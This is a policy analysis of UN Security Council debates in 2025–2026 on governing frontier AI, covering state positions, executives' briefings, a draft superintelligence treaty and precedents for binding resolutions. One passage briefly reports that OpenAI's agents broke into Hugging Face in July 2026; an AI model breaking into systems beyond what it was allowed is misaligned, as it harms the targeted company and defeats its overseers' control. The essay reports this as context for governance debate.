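At the Council's first meeting on AI, China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people (ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*). At the second, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI was outpacing the world's ability to govern it (United Nations' *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That 'AI' Must Never Equal 'Advancing Inequality'*). He has repeatedly called for a binding ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control,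 but this would mainly constrain armies, not private developers.

By the September 2025 debate the United States had turned against global governance of AI. The Stimson Center describes speakers who moved between disinformation, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and extremism without agreeing which of these the Council should address. Slovenia made one of the more practical suggestions, that the Council receive regular briefings. Russia's delegate, Dmitry Polyansky, said the AI race could threaten humanity's existence as an arms race could, but he thought it premature for the Council to discuss AI. According to the Russian state agency TASS, he complained that Western states were over-represented on the Council and might impose their approach on everyone else.

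Slovenia organised the four-country statement as its term on the Council ended. The signatories recall the Council's responsibility for peace and commit to "remain seized of the implications of AI", but the Stimson Center points out that the statement takes no position on how to govern the technology. France was the only permanent member to support the statement.

Council members would find a binding text about AI companies harder to agree on than a non-binding one about terrorism, and even that has reportedly been difficult. On 11 September 2026, 25 years after the attacks on the United States, members were due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism, which is non-binding but needs the agreement of all fifteen. It would have been the Council's first on the subject in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) mentions reports of tense talks beforehand, partly over new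 language on technology.

### The briefing of 23 September 2026

France called the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the risk of people losing control of them. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it makes dual-use expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to obtain. A government that wanted the Council to declare a threat to the peace could start from the same argument.

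Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)). He also wanted states to be able to verify each other's commitments and to tell one another about serious incidents (Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'*). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels for governments and operators of essential networks to share newly found weaknesses (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

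Amodei's ban would mostly repeat Resolution 1540, which already covers a terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a pathogen. A new resolution could more usefully oblige states to make developers test whether their chatbots can help someone make a pathogen, and block that help.

Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said instead that the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI. He defended open models but wanted better disclosure of incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The company used a Chinese model against them because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. This complicates drafting strict controls, since restrictions that hinder an attacker can also hinder the victim.

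The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, went further than the executives. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for frontier AI licensing, and Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he urged governments to set up binding international frameworks. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them in a race. But neither he nor the other guests seem to have asked the Council to write the rules itself.

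### A resolution that asks and does not order

On 19 October the Council adopted a resolution that deals indirectly with technology companies. Resolution 2832 concerns children in armed conflict, whom armed groups recruit through social media and games. It asks states to take national measures to reduce the risk that digital technologies lead to violence against children, and to create ways to report abuses, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. States should also consider encouraging companies to design products that reduce these children's exposure to harmful content and contact, the Egyptian outlet El Balad reports.

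This resolution has the basic structure of Resolution 1540, but its requests to governments are not orders, and its subject is one nobody wants to vote against. Even so, members negotiated for months, partly over how to cooperate with technology companies. The vote was unanimous, but the United States, Russia, China and Somalia expressed reservations afterwards.

The Center on International Cooperation at New York University concludes in *Aware but Unwired* (2026) that the permanent members lack the consensus to create a Council body or agenda item for AI. It recommends making better use of existing arrangements, through regular briefings and a clearer account of when AI-related dangers amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39. Those steps would help to prepare an AI resolution.

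### Where governments stand in late 2026

The United States appears least open to such a resolution. Michael Kratsios told the September meeting that it "totally rejects" any global scheme to control superintelligence, Trump's preferred name for advanced AI. He urged each government to legislate for its own people (Anews' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026)). Resolution 1540 also works through national legislation, but the United States objects to other governments deciding what its law must contain. It might therefore accept a resolution that encourages national laws, but would almost certainly veto one that requires them.

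The United States is doing little at the federal level to regulate private AI developers by law. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A binding AI resolution would require the United States to replace it with something closer to a statute.

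China asks for much more international governance. Fu Cong told the same meeting that states should agree by consensus on a global system with technical standards and emergency measures as soon as possible, according to CNews, a Russian technology site. He wanted technology companies to be regulated by law, but also attacked "certain major Powers" for using monopoly to keep their lead (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). When Western AI executives called for tighter limits on chip sales to China, its foreign ministry replied that talk of threats and malicious competition made cooperation harder. China is very unlikely to vote for an AI resolution that would turn American chip restrictions into a universal duty.

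It is hard to know how much binding control China would accept over its own developers, because as long as the United States blocks a global system, China can support one without having to accept its restrictions.

Russia's deputy ambassador told the September meeting that Russia wants each state to decide its own controls on AI, and wants any international dialogue to be inclusive and to proceed by consensus (Xinhua). In October its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said he saw no convincing grounds for further limits on military AI. He argued that technology becomes a threat to peace only in the wrong hands (TASS). This argument is fairly close to the reasoning behind Resolution 1540. It could support a resolution about terrorists who use AI, but not a finding that developing certain models is itself a threat.

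France and Britain are the permanent members most likely to vote for such a resolution. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wants states to write common rules within the UN. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, asked for rigorous testing and for governments to be able to see what AI companies are doing. Britain will pursue a single set of global principles and standards, and plans to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). G20 agreements aren't binding, but the group includes the United States and China and has no formal veto.

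Developing countries often fear exclusion from AI at least as much as its dangers. In 2025 Guyana and Somalia warned the Council of "digital colonialism", and Algeria said Africa must not become a laboratory for other people's technology. India's ambassador told the November 2026 debate that misuse of AI by terrorists and non-State actors was "a matter of grave concern", but he also attacked the use of export controls and licensing to deny countries technology (ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026)). India therefore shares the aim of an AI resolution modelled on 1540 but rejects two of its main tools.

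In November, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) describes the text as opposing monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calling for wider access for developing nations. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Western states objected particularly to the parts on technology sharing, according to CNews. Both outlets are Russian and rely on a Russian diplomat's account, so their version of Western motives should be read with some caution. Russia's sponsorship may also have influenced some votes. Still, the count suggests that many states would want a promise of access to AI in return for new duties, and that Western governments would resist a broad promise.

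### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump hosted Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the day after the Council's briefing. The two governments then agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

This is a small step, and a warning about one incident does not prevent the next. But it gives the two governments a reason to agree on what counts as a serious incident. Bengio had asked the Council for a shared definition, and an AI resolution would need one too. American officials who reject global governance have also now accepted that some AI accidents are a legitimate concern of other governments.

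### Treaties, agencies and parallel laws

States could also agree on binding rules without starting in the Council. The most drastic of the detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also move all but small groups of advanced chips into registered facilities open to inspection, and restrict research that makes dangerous training cheaper.

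The limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold, and Llama 3 405B exceeded it almost forty times over in 2024. Developers could keep running existing models but would have to stop training anything like today's best ones. The draft addresses the problem of cheaper training more seriously than any law in force does. It also asks Washington and Beijing to give up their AI race, and acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist.

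Belfield's proposals are less demanding. He suggests national regulation, an international agency that would set standards and check how states apply them, and a non-proliferation agreement built around access to advanced chips, which would give countries a material reason to join. But the United States would have to share control over chip access, its best bargaining tool, with the kind of agency it opposes.

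The General Assembly has the widest membership but the least power. In August 2025 it set up the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all states. Neither can bind a government or a company. But any later treaty or resolution would need an account of the danger that doesn't come from one government or from a developer, and the panel can supply one. It has already published an analysis of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

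Matching national laws are the only route that already constrains developers. No state can veto another's statute, and a large market can regulate foreign companies that sell there, as the European Union does with AI models. Governments can also copy each other's tests without signing anything. This is roughly what Kratsios recommends, although his own government has been slow to do it. But matching laws leave haven states free to stay out, and any parliament can repeal its own law when a rival seems to be getting ahead.

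### Could the Council extend an agreement made elsewhere?

The Council can act quickly once rival powers have agreed on the terms outside it. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States and Russia agreed in Geneva on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. The Council voted unanimously to make the plan binding thirteen days later. In July 2015, it endorsed the Iran nuclear deal six days after negotiators finished it.

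An AI resolution could follow a similar order. The United States and China would first agree on a few duties, perhaps to protect the weights of their most capable models and to report serious incidents. Other states that host large data centres would then join them. The Council could then oblige all remaining states to apply the same minimum to private developers. This would prevent developers from avoiding the duties by moving to another state, while requiring little of countries that have no such developers. A clause like paragraph 5 of Resolution 1540 could keep the Council from reinterpreting the original agreement.

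Syria and Iran are imperfect precedents, because the great powers were making rules for other states. With AI, the United States and China would have to accept the main duties before asking others to. Otherwise the resolution would look like an attempt by the two leading countries to keep competitors out, and India, for one, would probably say so. In return, other states would probably want access, such as a right to buy chips or use powerful models for peaceful purposes once they meet the minimum requirements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a comparable promise, and developing states have complained for decades about how the nuclear suppliers keep it.

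The Council is very unlikely to adopt a binding resolution on frontier AI development for now. A non-binding text on AI incidents looks possible, as does a mention of AI in the Council's next resolution on 1540, perhaps after the review due by December 2027. Neither would constrain private development much.

A disaster could lead the Council to adopt such a resolution within weeks, as the attacks of September 2001 led it to adopt Resolution 1373 on terrorist financing. The break-in at Hugging Face was evidently not serious enough. If something worse happens, the Council may legislate before governments have agreed on what they are controlling, just as it adopted Resolution 1373 without an agreed definition of terrorism.
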